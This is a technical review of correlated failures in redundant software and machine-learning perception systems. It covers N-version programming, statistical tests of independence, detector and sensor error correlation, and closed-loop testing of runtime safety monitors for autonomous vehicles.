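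Some of the shared failures came from the same misunderstanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision that the task required. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed in all 37 of those cases. When asked which parts of the task were hardest, the students gave similar answers, which is consistent with the idea of a difficulty function.

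### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the programs came from a casual student exercise, that the task was too small to allow much diversity, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. In their own study at UCLA, six teams each wrote a flight-control program in a different language, and only one identical pair was found among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. They concluded that a disciplined development process would have prevented most of the faults that Knight and Leveson found.

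Knight and Leveson argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults doesn't test independence. Two programs can fail on the same input because of quite different faults, as happened in many of the coincident failures in their experiment. The UCLA group had published no failure rates for its flight-control programs and no statistical test. Its specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ.

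The most persuasive part of the reply is a replication. A NASA team that included John Kelly, one of the critics, ran 20 programs on 921,000 cases and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Some development process might still produce independent failures, but the critics had no data showing that theirs did.

Knight and Leveson found that redundancy improved reliability, although readers have often taken their experiment to show that it is useless. The average program failed on 0.07% of cases, while the average group of three, taking a majority vote, failed on 0.004%. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed on only about 0.0001%. Littlewood and colleagues add that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

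According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Hatton partially replicated the experiment with a different task and also found that the versions did not fail independently, but later showed that using several versions can still bring useful gains without independence. The question is topical again because language models can write many versions of a program cheaply. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) sets up a test of whether such programs fail together, using twelve models, 224 problems and five programming languages.

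### Testing for dependence

The standard way to test whether two yes-or-no variables are related is the chi-squared test, which compares the counts in a two-by-two table with the counts that independence predicts. Suppose two detectors each fail on 400 of 10,000 frames, and both fail on 40. The numbers in brackets are the independent predictions:

| | Detector B wrong | Detector B right |
|---|---|---|
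| Detector A wrong | 40 (16) | 360 (384) |
| Detector A right | 360 (384) | 9,240 (9,216) |

For each cell, the test squares the difference between the two numbers and divides by the prediction. Here every difference is 24, and the four results add up to 39. If the errors were independent, the total would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the test rejects independence.

For a two-by-two table, the chi-squared total equals Nρ², where N is the number of frames. The correlation in this example is 0.0625, so the total is 10,000 × 0.0625², or about 39. Similar neighbouring video frames can inflate this total. If the 10,000 frames are worth only 1,000 unrelated ones, the total should be about 3.9, barely enough to reject independence. A developer should therefore count separate events or widely spaced frames.

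A result below 3.84 does not establish independence, because the test may have had too little data. With 10,000 unrelated frames, it will usually miss a correlation of 0.01, since Nρ² is only 1. The test also becomes unreliable when the predicted number of joint failures is very small. A common rule of thumb is that every cell should have a predicted count of at least five, which requires 5 million frames if each detector fails on 1 frame in 1,000.

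Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, propose a chi-squared test for dependence between the failures of two obstacle detection channels on a driverless freight train. Each channel has its own camera. One uses a neural network, and the other preferably uses conventional image processing. The train brakes if either channel reports an obstacle. If the test finds dependence, the developers retrain the network on different data or change its structure.

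Gleirscher and colleagues apply the test to the channels' reasons rather than to their errors. For each image, an explanation method marks the pixels that were essential to each channel's answer, and the test checks whether the two sets of pixels are related. If the sets are unrelated, the researchers conclude that the errors are independent too. This does not require joint failures, which are rare. But the conclusion does not follow, because one channel may rely on an obstacle's outline and the other on its surface, and both may still miss a grey boulder on grey gravel. The researchers also leave out fog, snow and sandstorms, because they expect at least one channel to notice that its images are useless and stop the train. That may be reasonable for dense fog, but thin fog can hide a distant obstacle while leaving the rest of the image clear.

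Their final result depends heavily on the channels failing independently. If each channel misses 4% of obstacles, both channels in a pair miss 0.04², or 0.16%. The full design uses three such pairs and fails only if all three miss the obstacle. With two obstacles or degraded images a day, this gives 3.4 dangerous failures per 10 billion hours. The limit is 1 per 10 million hours, so the design seems to be almost 300 times below it. But a common cause that made all six channels miss one obstacle in 800,000 would exceed the limit, and a test on a realistic number of images could easily fail to reveal it.

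### How much data it takes to prove a low correlation

Safety engineers value independence between detectors largely because it would reduce the testing they need. To show directly, with 95% confidence, that two detectors fail together on no more than 1 frame in a million, they must test about 3 million unrelated frames with no joint failures. A system with a true joint failure rate of 1 in a million would have only a 5% chance of passing this test.

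If the detectors were known to be independent, we would only need to show that each fails on no more than 1 frame in 1,000. That takes about 3,700 frames per detector without a failure, or roughly 1/400 as much data in total.

The saving disappears once the engineers have to prove the independence as well. Gottschalk and colleagues work this out in three steps:

1. In the formula ρp + p², the extra term is no larger than the independent one only if ρ is at most p, which here is 0.001.
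2. If the true correlation is zero, an estimate from N frames typically misses it by about 1/√N. To be confident that ρ is below 0.001, the engineers need z/√N to be at most 0.001, where z is about 2 for 95% confidence.
3. Solving for N gives z²/p², which is z² divided by the tolerated joint failure rate of 1 in a million.

This test needs between 2.7 and 3.8 million frames, depending on whether it also has to rule out a negative correlation. The direct test needed about as many. Even then, a correlation of exactly 0.001 would allow two joint failures per million frames instead of one.

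This is because the two failure rates are easy to estimate, so nearly all the uncertainty about ρ comes from the number of joint failures. To show that the correlation is tiny, the engineers must show that joint failures are extremely rare, which is what the direct test measures. The step 2 approximation is also rough when failures are this rare, so these frame counts give only the approximate scale of the problem.

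Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that showing directly that a vehicle's perception is safer than a human driver's would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled frames, which is impractical. Using two subsystems that fail independently would reduce this to 52 million in the most favourable case, but a correlation of just 0.01 between their failures would raise it to 37 billion. In their experiments with small image classifiers, chi-squared tests rejected independence in every configuration of training data, architecture and starting weights, and the correlations were far above 0.01.

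Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that, at the failure rates life-critical systems require, experiments can't justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it without experimental support.

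Engineers can support a more modest claim about a monitor by measuring its conditional miss rate, which does not require assuming independence. If the monitor catches all of 29 separate failures, they can be 95% confident that it misses no more than 10% of failures in those conditions. Collecting 29 failures from a detector that fails on 1 frame in 1,000 takes about 29,000 unrelated frames. Showing that the monitor misses no more than 0.1% would take almost 3,000 failures, all of them caught, which again requires about 3 million frames.

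## What separate data, architectures and sensors change

Developers can make two networks less alike by giving them different starting weights, training data, architectures or sensors. Several experiments have measured how much each change reduces shared errors. Nearly all of them compare two models doing the same task, so they are only indirect evidence about a monitor and the component it checks.

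### Changing one thing at a time

Gottschalk and colleagues ran the most direct experiment. They trained pairs of small networks on two sets of tiny images, EMNIST (handwritten letters) and CIFAR10 (colour pictures of animals and machines). The networks in a pair could share or differ in their training images, architecture and initialiser (the rule for drawing random starting weights). They ran each combination ten times.

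| What differs | EMNIST: correlation | Accuracy | Both wrong | CIFAR10: correlation | Accuracy | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only chance | 0.71 | 91.2% | 6.5% | 0.73 | 72.3% | 22% |
| Architecture | 0.71 | 91.1% | 6.5% | 0.74 | 72.1% | 23% |
| Training images | 0.58 | 89.7% | 6.5% | 0.66 | 66.1% | 26% |
| All three | 0.58 | 89.6% | 6.5% | 0.65 | 66.3% | 26% |

The "both wrong" columns come from applying the joint-failure formula to the published correlations and accuracies, assuming the two networks in each pair are equally accurate.

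Changing the architecture made no difference, but the change was small, only adding a third convolutional layer to the existing two. Training the networks on separate images clearly lowered the correlation but did not make joint failures rarer, because each network also made more errors. On EMNIST the two effects cancelled out, and on CIFAR10 the networks trained on separate images failed together more often.

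Some of that loss may come from how much data each network had. The paper states that every network learned from half of the training images, to keep the comparison fair. If so, a network's accuracy should not depend on which half its partner used, yet on CIFAR10 it fell by 6 points when the networks used separate data. The networks with shared data probably learned from more images. A developer with a fixed labelling budget faces the same loss, since splitting a data set leaves each network with half.

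The researchers also tested whether difficulty explains the overlap. If two networks fail together only because some images are hard for both, their errors should be unrelated among images of equal difficulty. The researchers sorted the images into eight equal groups by the networks' own uncertainty, as a stand-in for difficulty. For the EMNIST pair that differed in all three respects, the correlation between their errors was 0.27 in the most uncertain group and at least 0.98 in the four most confident ones. Confident errors are rare, so the high figures probably rest on few images. But shared confident errors are the worst kind for a cross-check, because neither low confidence nor disagreement gives a warning.

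### Training two networks to err differently

Gottschalk and colleagues then tried to train the networks to make different errors. Whenever one network gave a wrong answer, they penalized the other for giving that answer any probability. If one network read an "a" as an "o", the other learned to avoid "o" for that image.

The heaviest penalty reduced the correlation on EMNIST to below 0.3, but it also reduced average accuracy from 91% to about 72%. The lost accuracy outweighs the lower correlation, because two networks that are each wrong on 28% of images would fail together on 7.8% of them even if their errors were independent, and the original pair failed together on only 6.5%. A mild penalty, which gave a correlation of about 0.5, worked better and raised the accuracy of the pair's combined answer by almost one point from 93.5%.

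These networks were tiny even for 2021, and they were wrong on 9% to 34% of images. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (Doran and Reif, 2020) compared much more accurate networks, though on an easier task, recognising handwritten digits. A fully connected network, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer, was wrong on 1.6% of 10,000 test images, and a convolutional network was wrong on 0.42%.

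The fully connected network and the convolutional network gave the same wrong digit for 19 images, so the fully connected network repeated 45% of the convolutional network's errors despite its very different architecture. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on fewer than one image. Two convolutional networks that differed only in the precision of their activations gave the same wrong digit for 21 images, only two more than the pair with different architectures.

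Doran and Reif also trained two convolutional networks on separate halves of the data and added their outputs. The combination was right on 99.57% of the test images, compared with 99.58% for a single network trained on all the data.

### Larger image classifiers

To compare errors across models with different accuracies, researchers often use error consistency, also known as Cohen's kappa. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, define it as

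κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models agree on a frame when both are right or both are wrong, and expected agreement is calculated as if their errors were independent. The two detectors in the chi-squared example each fail on 400 of 10,000 frames and fail together on 40. They agree on 92.8% of frames and would agree on 92.32% if their errors were independent, so κ is 0.0048/0.0768, or 0.0625. When two models have equal error rates, as here, κ equals the Pearson correlation between their errors.

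The comparison covered sixteen convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The highest consistency on line drawings was 0.793, between an 18-layer and a 121-layer network from different design families. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, average consistency was 0.33 between two people but only 0.07 between a person and a standard network. By this measure, a human supervisor is more separate from a network than a second network is, at least for unusual pictures shown for a fifth of a second.

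*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) was a follow-up that tested 52 models, including vision transformers and networks that had learned without labels. Most of the models still made the same errors. One label-free method, SimCLR, handled noise and low contrast unusually well. This came from the altered images it trained on rather than its training objective, since ordinary supervised networks did just as well when they trained on images altered in the same way.

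Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, found that larger changes in training do separate errors. They compared 82 models, most of them with a ResNet-50 that was right on about 76% of ImageNet photographs. For each model they report the share of images on which exactly one of the two was right. If the error rates are p₁ and p₂ and this share is d, both are wrong on (p₁ + p₂ − d)/2 of the images. For a second ResNet-50 with new starting weights, that is (0.238 + 0.238 − 0.085)/2, or 19.6%, so the second network repeated 82% of the first one's errors. The same calculation for other models gives:

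| Second model | What differs from the ResNet-50 | Correlation | ResNet-50's errors repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Starting weights | 0.77 | 82% |
| DenseNet-121 | Architecture, still convolutional | 0.71 | 79% |
| ViT-B/16 | Architecture, a transformer | 0.60 | 73% |
| SimCLR | Objective | 0.65 | 74% |
| CLIP, small, with a classifier trained on ImageNet | Data and objective | 0.54 | 66% |
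| CLIP, large, without ImageNet training | Data and objective | 0.41 | 54% |
| ALIGN, without ImageNet training | Data and objective | 0.37 | 53% |

The figures are approximate, because this formula gives higher counts of images that both models got wrong than the paper reports separately. ALIGN, like CLIP, learned to match pictures with text from a different collection. If errors were independent, each of these models would have repeated about a quarter of the ResNet-50's errors, but even the most separate ones repeated more than half.

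The table can't show whether the data or the objective mattered more, since CLIP and ALIGN changed both. More data of a similar kind may not be enough to lower the correlation. A transformer trained on a larger version of ImageNet had a correlation of 0.65 with the ResNet-50, no lower than that of the transformer in the table.

The small CLIP model gives a cleaner comparison because it was tested both with and without a classifier trained on ImageNet. Without the classifier, it picks the class whose name best matches the picture. This version had a lower correlation with the ResNet-50, at about 0.40, but it repeated 71% of the ResNet-50's errors, compared with 66% for the version with the classifier, because it was right on only 63% of images. Choosing the version with the lower correlation would therefore have meant choosing the worse backup.

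At the other extreme, a developer can run the same model twice. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) did this with six vision-language models on a path-tracing task whose answer is a sequence of eight colours. Error consistency between runs ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. When two runs both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time.

Comparing one detector's output over time or between two cameras has a similar weakness. *Failing to Learn* (2017) used inconsistencies in these comparisons to find detector errors in unlabelled driving data. The method can find an object that the detector lost for a few frames, but not one that it never detected.

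### Several detectors in one car

Tests with object detectors are rarer. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) drove a car through the CARLA simulator and recorded 2,000 images per camera. They listed every true object and every false box in each image and measured the share of these on which all the detectors were wrong. The share was 19.4% for YOLOv8n, the smallest YOLOv8 model, on its own. The table shows the effect of adding a second detector or camera. The last column gives the pair's mAP when the system keeps every box that either one proposes.

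| Added to YOLOv8n | Errors shared by both | mAP of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.4% | 0.522 |
| Same detector, camera 30 cm to the left | 15.5% | 0.436 |
| YOLOv11n | 14.5% | 0.509 |
| SSD | 15.3% | 0.487 |
| RT-DETR | 9.6% | 0.581 |
| FCOS | 7.8% | 0.585 |

Nagao and Machida conclude that pairs with different architectures cover each other's errors better than pairs from the same family. But adding SSD, whose architecture is quite unlike YOLO's, helped no more than adding a newer YOLO. SSD was also the weakest of the detectors they scored individually, with an mAP of 0.427, compared with 0.570 for FCOS. FCOS is also a much larger network than YOLOv8n, so part of its advantage probably comes from being a better detector.

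The measure is also flawed because it can improve when the second detector finds nobody the first one missed. The second detector's false boxes are added to the total, and they count as covered because the first detector did not make those errors. Suppose the first detector misses two of ten pedestrians, a share of 20%. If the second misses the same two and reports ten people who aren't there, both detectors are wrong on only two of twenty items, and the share falls to 10%.

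The extra camera does badly partly because the researchers compared its boxes with where objects appear in the centre camera's image. The extra camera is 30 cm to the side, so its boxes don't line up with those positions, especially for nearby objects. A real system would correct for the offset, but its two cameras would still be of the same kind and look through almost the same fog.

### Another view and another sensor

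Gottschalk and colleagues simulated separate sensors by showing five networks the same three-dimensional digit from five angles. The average correlation between the networks' errors was about 0.25, much lower than for networks that received identical images. Each network was wrong on 18% to 30% of digits, and all five were wrong on 3%. If their errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong on only 0.09%. Five views of one clean shape are also a poor model of a camera and a lidar in traffic.

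In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector, StreamPETR, and a lidar detector, TransFusion-L, on real sensor data from the same nuScenes drives. They recorded which detectors found each of 187,544 annotated objects. Both found 37.8%, only the camera detector found 8.6%, only the lidar detector found 22.4%, and neither found 31.2%.

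The camera detector therefore missed 53.6% of objects and the lidar detector 39.8%. Independent misses would coincide on 0.536 × 0.398, or 21.3%, of objects. The paper gives no correlation, but its published shares imply one of about 0.40. The last three columns below come from the same calculation for each distance band:

| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both miss if independent | Correlation | Camera's misses that lidar repeats |
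|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 | 28% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 | 46% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 | 57% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 | 76% |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 | 58% |

The two sensors' misses are closest to independent within 10 metres, where it is too late to stop from 50 km/h. At the distances where a warning would help most, the lidar detector also missed roughly half of the objects that the camera detector missed.

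A simple monitor could raise an alarm whenever the lidar detector finds an object that the camera detector misses. The last column would be its conditional miss rate per object. Its false alarm rate is unknown because the study recorded only whether the detectors found real objects, not their false detections.

Many of these misses are less serious than they sound. An object counted as found only if the predicted box, viewed from above, overlapped the true one by at least 30% of their combined area. For a pedestrian with a box 70 cm square, a position error of 38 cm is enough to count as a miss. A car would still brake for a pedestrian placed 38 cm too far away, so the table overstates how often both sensors give no warning.

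### Why two sensors miss the same objects

Distance is an obvious shared cause of misses, because a faraway object covers fewer pixels and reflects fewer laser pulses. The overall figures in the published table match those for its four distance bands only if the bands contain about 8%, 42%, 29% and 21% of the objects, from nearest to farthest. With those shares, if misses were independent within each band, both detectors would miss the same 23.6% of objects, compared with 21.3% under full independence and 31.2% in reality. Differences between the bands therefore account for only about a quarter of the excess over full independence, and most of it comes from causes that vary among objects at similar distances.

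Occlusion is one likely cause. A parked van blocks both light and laser pulses, so a pedestrian behind it is hard to find with either sensor. Small size is another likely cause, because few laser pulses hit a small object and it covers few pixels in the image, which leaves both detectors with little data. Cao and colleagues found that when a pedestrian was far away and had few laser returns, both detectors failed 82% of the time.

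Small objects nearby are different, because an image can still show a traffic cone clearly when the laser hits it only a few times. The camera detector was the only one to find 16.8% of cones, compared with 2.9% of trucks. The sensors therefore complement each other more on small objects, but this doesn't make those objects safer. The error correlation, calculated as before, is about 0.31 for pedestrians and 0.49 for cars, yet 37% of pedestrians were missed by both detectors, compared with 23% of cars.

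Separate sensors also don't remove the causes of joint misses that come from how the detectors were developed. Both detectors learned from nuScenes drives in the same two cities, so a type of vehicle missing from those drives is new to both. They also learned from the same annotators' boxes. If the annotators overlooked an object because no sensor had recorded it clearly, the test doesn't count a joint miss when both detectors overlook it too.

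The study doesn't cover weather or lighting, where the two sensors might differ most. Darkness impairs a camera but has little effect on a lidar, which supplies its own light, while dense fog impairs both. The figures also depend on the detectors. With an older camera detector, the share of pedestrians that only the camera side found was 6.4% instead of 13.7%.

### The missing experiment on monitors

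No published study seems to have measured how a monitor's misses change when only its separation from the component varies. The landing study by Dario and colleagues comes fairly close, since its residual hazard counts the detector failures that the monitors miss. But its three monitors differ in method as well as input, so it can't show what separation contributes. Zimmermann and colleagues found that a monitor reading only DINO's features was weaker than their fused one, but they also changed how the monitor combined its inputs.

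A proper experiment would use one detector and one set of held-out failure labels. Researchers would train several monitors that differ in one respect, such as their training images or sensor, and set them to the same false alarm rate. They would then compare the monitors' conditional miss rates overall and in each condition, such as fog or occlusion. Listing the individual failures each monitor missed would be even more informative, because two monitors with equal miss rates may miss different pedestrians.

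Until someone does this, the results for pairs of detectors and classifiers are the best guide, and they could be wrong in either direction. A monitor's task is easier than a second detector's, but a more separate monitor can have less information about the component it checks.

### Which separation to try first

The table ranks the options by how much they are likely to reduce joint failures, from most to least. The measured correlations come from different tasks and error rates, so they are only a rough guide to the order.

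| What to separate | Error correlation in these tests | What the two models still share |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 0.16 to 0.51, rising with distance | Occlusion, distance, small objects, and often the training drives and annotators |
| Training data and objective together, as with a foundation model | 0.37 to 0.54 | The camera, with its fog, glare and darkness, and scenes that are rare in any collection |
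| Architecture | 0.60 to 0.74 | The camera, and the gaps and wrong labels in the training data |
| Training images from the same collection | 0.58 to 0.66 | The camera, the collection's gaps and the annotation rules |
| Starting weights | 0.71 to 0.77 | Everything except chance differences in training |
| Nothing, running the same model again | 0.64 to 0.96 (kappa) | Everything, including the weights |

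Using a second architecture ranks above splitting one dataset, even though it gives higher correlations, because the second network can still learn from all the data. In Gottschalk and colleagues' tests, splitting the data lowered the correlation but did not reduce joint failures.

The order of the first two rows is a judgement, because the overall correlation between camera and lidar (0.40) is almost the same as that between a ResNet-50 and the large CLIP model (0.41). A second sensor comes first because it can record a pedestrian who doesn't appear in the camera image, and a second network reading that image can't recover the missing pedestrian. If a vehicle has only a camera, the best choice is a model with different training data and a different objective, and developers should add its features to the detector's own rather than replace them.

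## Testing the monitor in the loop and after each update

A monitor that catches most failures in recorded data may still not make the vehicle safer. An alarm prevents a crash only if it comes while the vehicle can still react, concerns an error that affects the planned motion, and triggers a safe fallback. Researchers can't test this on recordings, because the recorded car does not react to the alarm. They instead run a closed-loop test, usually in a simulator, where the alarms change what the vehicle does, and count the crashes. They have to repeat the test after each software update, because the update changes the failures that the monitor has to catch.

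### Warnings before a simulated crash

SelfOracle, from *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2019), monitors networks that steer a simulated car from camera images. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. The autoencoder was trained only on sunny driving, so it reconstructs unfamiliar scenes badly, and a large reconstruction error triggers the alarm. SelfOracle is therefore an out-of-distribution detector, trained without failure labels.

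The tests of the SelfOracle monitor used 72 simulations in sun, darkness, rain, snow and fog. An alarm counted only if it came about four seconds before the car crashed or drove off the road. For one steering network, SelfOracle predicted 149 of 196 crashes and road departures (76%), with a false alarm rate of 13% in the difficult conditions and 4% in sunshine.

Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, built a monitor that gets its information from the steering network itself. ThirdEye computes an attention map, which shows how strongly each pixel affects the steering angle. The version in the table below measures how much this map changes between frames, on the assumption that it changes more when the network is unsure. The researchers tested it on 349 failures. These are the results for warnings three seconds ahead, with both monitors reacting to the highest score in a one-second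 window:

| Cause of the failures | ThirdEye: failures caught | Alarms that were correct | SelfOracle: failures caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather and darkness | 100% | 30% | 77% | 20% |
| Moderate weather | 94% | 33% | 93% | 23% |
| Damaged steering network | 100% | 69% | 54% | 40% |

The bottom row shows a test similar to a bad software update. The researchers used steering networks with deliberate faults, such as wrong labels in the training data, and drove them in ordinary sunshine. The images were similar to those SelfOracle was trained on, so it found little unusual in them. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) makes the same criticism, noting that SelfOracle's only connection to the steering network is their shared training set. SelfOracle therefore gives an image the same score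 however much the steering network changes.

The ThirdEye paper suggests that the damaged networks were uncertain throughout their drives, so the monitor may have achieved its perfect result by detecting bad networks rather than moments of danger. The alarms did not control the car in either study.

Both studies used simple lane-keeping networks, which are now out of date. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) monitored Apollo, Baidu's complete driving software, with its real perception modules running in the CARLA simulator. The monitor reads messages from the perception, prediction, planning and control modules over five frames and predicts whether the car will crash within three seconds.

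At a junction, the monitor warned of 98 out of 99 crashes, with a median warning time of 2.8 seconds. A simple rule based on time to collision warned of all 99, but only 1.1 seconds ahead, which is usually too late to stop from 50 km/h.

But the monitor also raised alarms on most of the drives that ended safely. The published precision implies at least one alarm in 26 of the 33 safe junction drives and in 42 of the 50 safe highway drives. Cheng and colleagues scored the warnings but didn't let them trigger the brakes. If the car had braked at each alarm, it would have interrupted most of the safe drives, and some of the crashes would have happened differently.

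### Errors that matter to the planned motion

Many perception errors don't affect a vehicle's route, and a vehicle that stopped for every error would make little progress. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, for example, treats a missed car as hazardous only if it is inside a region of interest. Total prediction error can also hide the mistakes that matter, as it did in *Not All Errors Matter* (2026). In that study, a simulated agent planned its moves using a noisy belief about which goal was active, and it walked into a hazard in 35 of 240 episodes, usually when the belief was wrong at a decision point.

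In *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles*, Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained a network called SPARQ to judge whether a perception error makes the current plan dangerous. Its inputs are the scene as the car perceives it, the position and speed of a road user that the car has missed, and the planned path. It rates the plan as safe, risky or safety-critical.

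The researchers made training examples from recorded Las Vegas traffic scenes by creating a difference between the true scene and the perceived one. Usually they deleted a vehicle from the perceived scene. If no vehicle was near the chosen position, they added one to the true scene instead. A planner then proposed paths based on the perceived scene, and a set of ranked traffic rules scored each path against the true scene. Avoiding a collision ranked highest, followed by staying on the road and obeying traffic lights.

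They compared SPARQ with methods that assume the missed road user could make any physically possible movement:

| Method | Safety-critical plans caught | Flagged plans that were safety-critical |
|---|---|---|
| SPARQ | 92% | 72% |
| Area the road user could reach at constant speed | 92% | 35% |
| Area it could reach at changing speed | 99% | 30% |
| Both vehicles steer towards a collision | 94% | 23% |

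The cautious methods caught at least as many dangerous plans as SPARQ, but most of their alarms were false. In the examples Chakraborty and colleagues show, these methods would accept only a complete stop.

SPARQ can also suggest a recovery by rating about 256 alternative paths in 0.024 seconds, and the car can switch to one rated safe. In one example, it found a lane change that avoided the undetected car. In another, no safe path was available, so it selected overtaking by leaving the road, which it rated as risky.

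These results come from recorded scenes, so the test doesn't show how other drivers would have responded to the recovery. The missed vehicles were also simulated, and a real detector's misses may be harder to handle. The largest gap is that SPARQ needs another monitor to locate the missed road user, but a frame-level failure predictor returns only a score. After an alarm, a developer could have SPARQ try many possible positions. In the one scene where the researchers did this, a missed vehicle near the car made the plan critical, while one at the edge of the map did not.

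*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) applies a similar idea before any alarm. It gives the planner hypothetical objects to find where an unseen object would change its decision, and uses this to choose where to run the detector. In closed-loop tests on 155 CARLA routes, each with three traffic variations, this method missed the fewest situations that required braking and caused the fewest unnecessary hard stops. The simulated car could avoid other road users only by braking, and the paper presents the test as a measure of braking behaviour, not of driving safety.

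### Whether the fallback is safe

Even a correct and timely alarm can lead to an accident. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) gives the example of a delivery drone that lands whenever its vision fails. If its vision fails above a busy road, landing is more dangerous than the failure itself.

Their controller avoids this by planning two paths at every step. One continues the mission, and the other must lead to a safe state without using the camera. The drone may continue only while the second path exists. In a simulation, the drone slowed before a road until it found a way across that always left it somewhere safe to land. A comparison controller looked for a landing path only after its vision had failed, and came down on the road.

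The researchers also simulated an aircraft that taxied using a camera. Its perception network had been trained on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, but the tests included rain, snow and darkness. When an autoencoder raised the alarm, the aircraft braked to a stop. The researchers calibrated the alarm on 100 runs and tested it on 900 more. They report that no aircraft left the runway when the permitted risk was set to 10%. More than 80% of the aircraft that stopped would otherwise have failed, and the other stops were unnecessary.

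Closed-loop tests from 2026 show several ways in which detecting a problem is not enough:

- *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examined 30 failed simulated drives. The fallback had activated in all 30 but could not rescue the mission, so better detection alone would probably have changed little.
- In one encounter in *AutoAgent0* (2026), a safety rule requested braking for animals crossing the road. The vehicle's software gave the original plan a higher score and kept driving, and the car crashed. In another encounter, a monitor based on the planner's uncertainty gave no sustained warning before the car hit a pedestrian.
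- *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) tested a driving model in 24 reconstructed scenes. Adding a stationary vehicle raised the rate of frontal collisions from about one in four runs to about four in five. The title describes the problem: the model perceives hazards without acting on them. A perception monitor may correctly stay silent in such a case.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) separates these causes by running 54 CARLA scenarios three times. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54, which showed that its controllers could handle them. With learned perception, it was safe in only 9. Adding a module that corrects the perception output at runtime made the car safe in 33 of the other 45 and kept it safe in the original 9. In the remaining 12, the car's true state lay outside the range that the module had learned to associate with the perception output.

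### How an improved driving network made the car less safe

All of these tests measure one version of the driving software. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested what happens to an unchanged monitor when the system it watches keeps learning.

The driving network learned by trial and error in the CARLA simulator and was saved at five stages of training. The monitor was a program with no learned parts, and it used lidar, which the driving network did not. It grouped the laser reflections into objects and compared two successive scans to estimate how fast the car was approaching each object. If the car was too close to an object to stop in time, the monitor applied the brakes.

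Each version of the network drove the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points, four traffic levels and four random seeds. Each drive first ran without the monitor until the car crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed the recorded actions with the monitor running. The monitor could raise alarms at any time but could brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. If it had braked earlier on a false alarm, the car might never have met the hazard, and the replay would not have shown whether the monitor could prevent that crash.

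Coverage here is the share of the network's crashes that the monitor prevented. The researchers calculated the crash rate with the monitor by multiplying the network's own crash rate by one minus the coverage. The table compares the second and fifth stages:

| Traffic | Crashes per km, network alone | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
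| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

With twice as many vehicles, the improved network caused 26% fewer crashes on its own but 18% more with the monitor. A developer who assumed that coverage had stayed the same would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per km for the improved car, 39% below the measured 0.174.

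Dividing the crashes into those the monitor could and could not prevent explains most of this. In default traffic, the second-stage network would have caused 0.38 preventable crashes per km and 0.12 that the monitor could not prevent. By the fifth stage, preventable crashes had fallen to about 0.17 per km, while the others were still at about 0.12. Training had removed many of the failures the monitor was good at catching, so it caught a smaller share of those that remained.

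Removing preventable crashes lowers coverage but can't raise the total number of crashes with the monitor on. With twice the vehicles, the crashes that the monitor could not prevent rose from 0.173 to 0.204 per km, so the later network must also have caused more of the crashes that the monitor was bad at preventing.

The monitor in this experiment was about as separate as a monitor can be, with its own sensor, a different design and no training data, yet its coverage fell by a quarter in default traffic. Separation alone doesn't determine the conditional miss rate, which also depends on where the monitored system fails.

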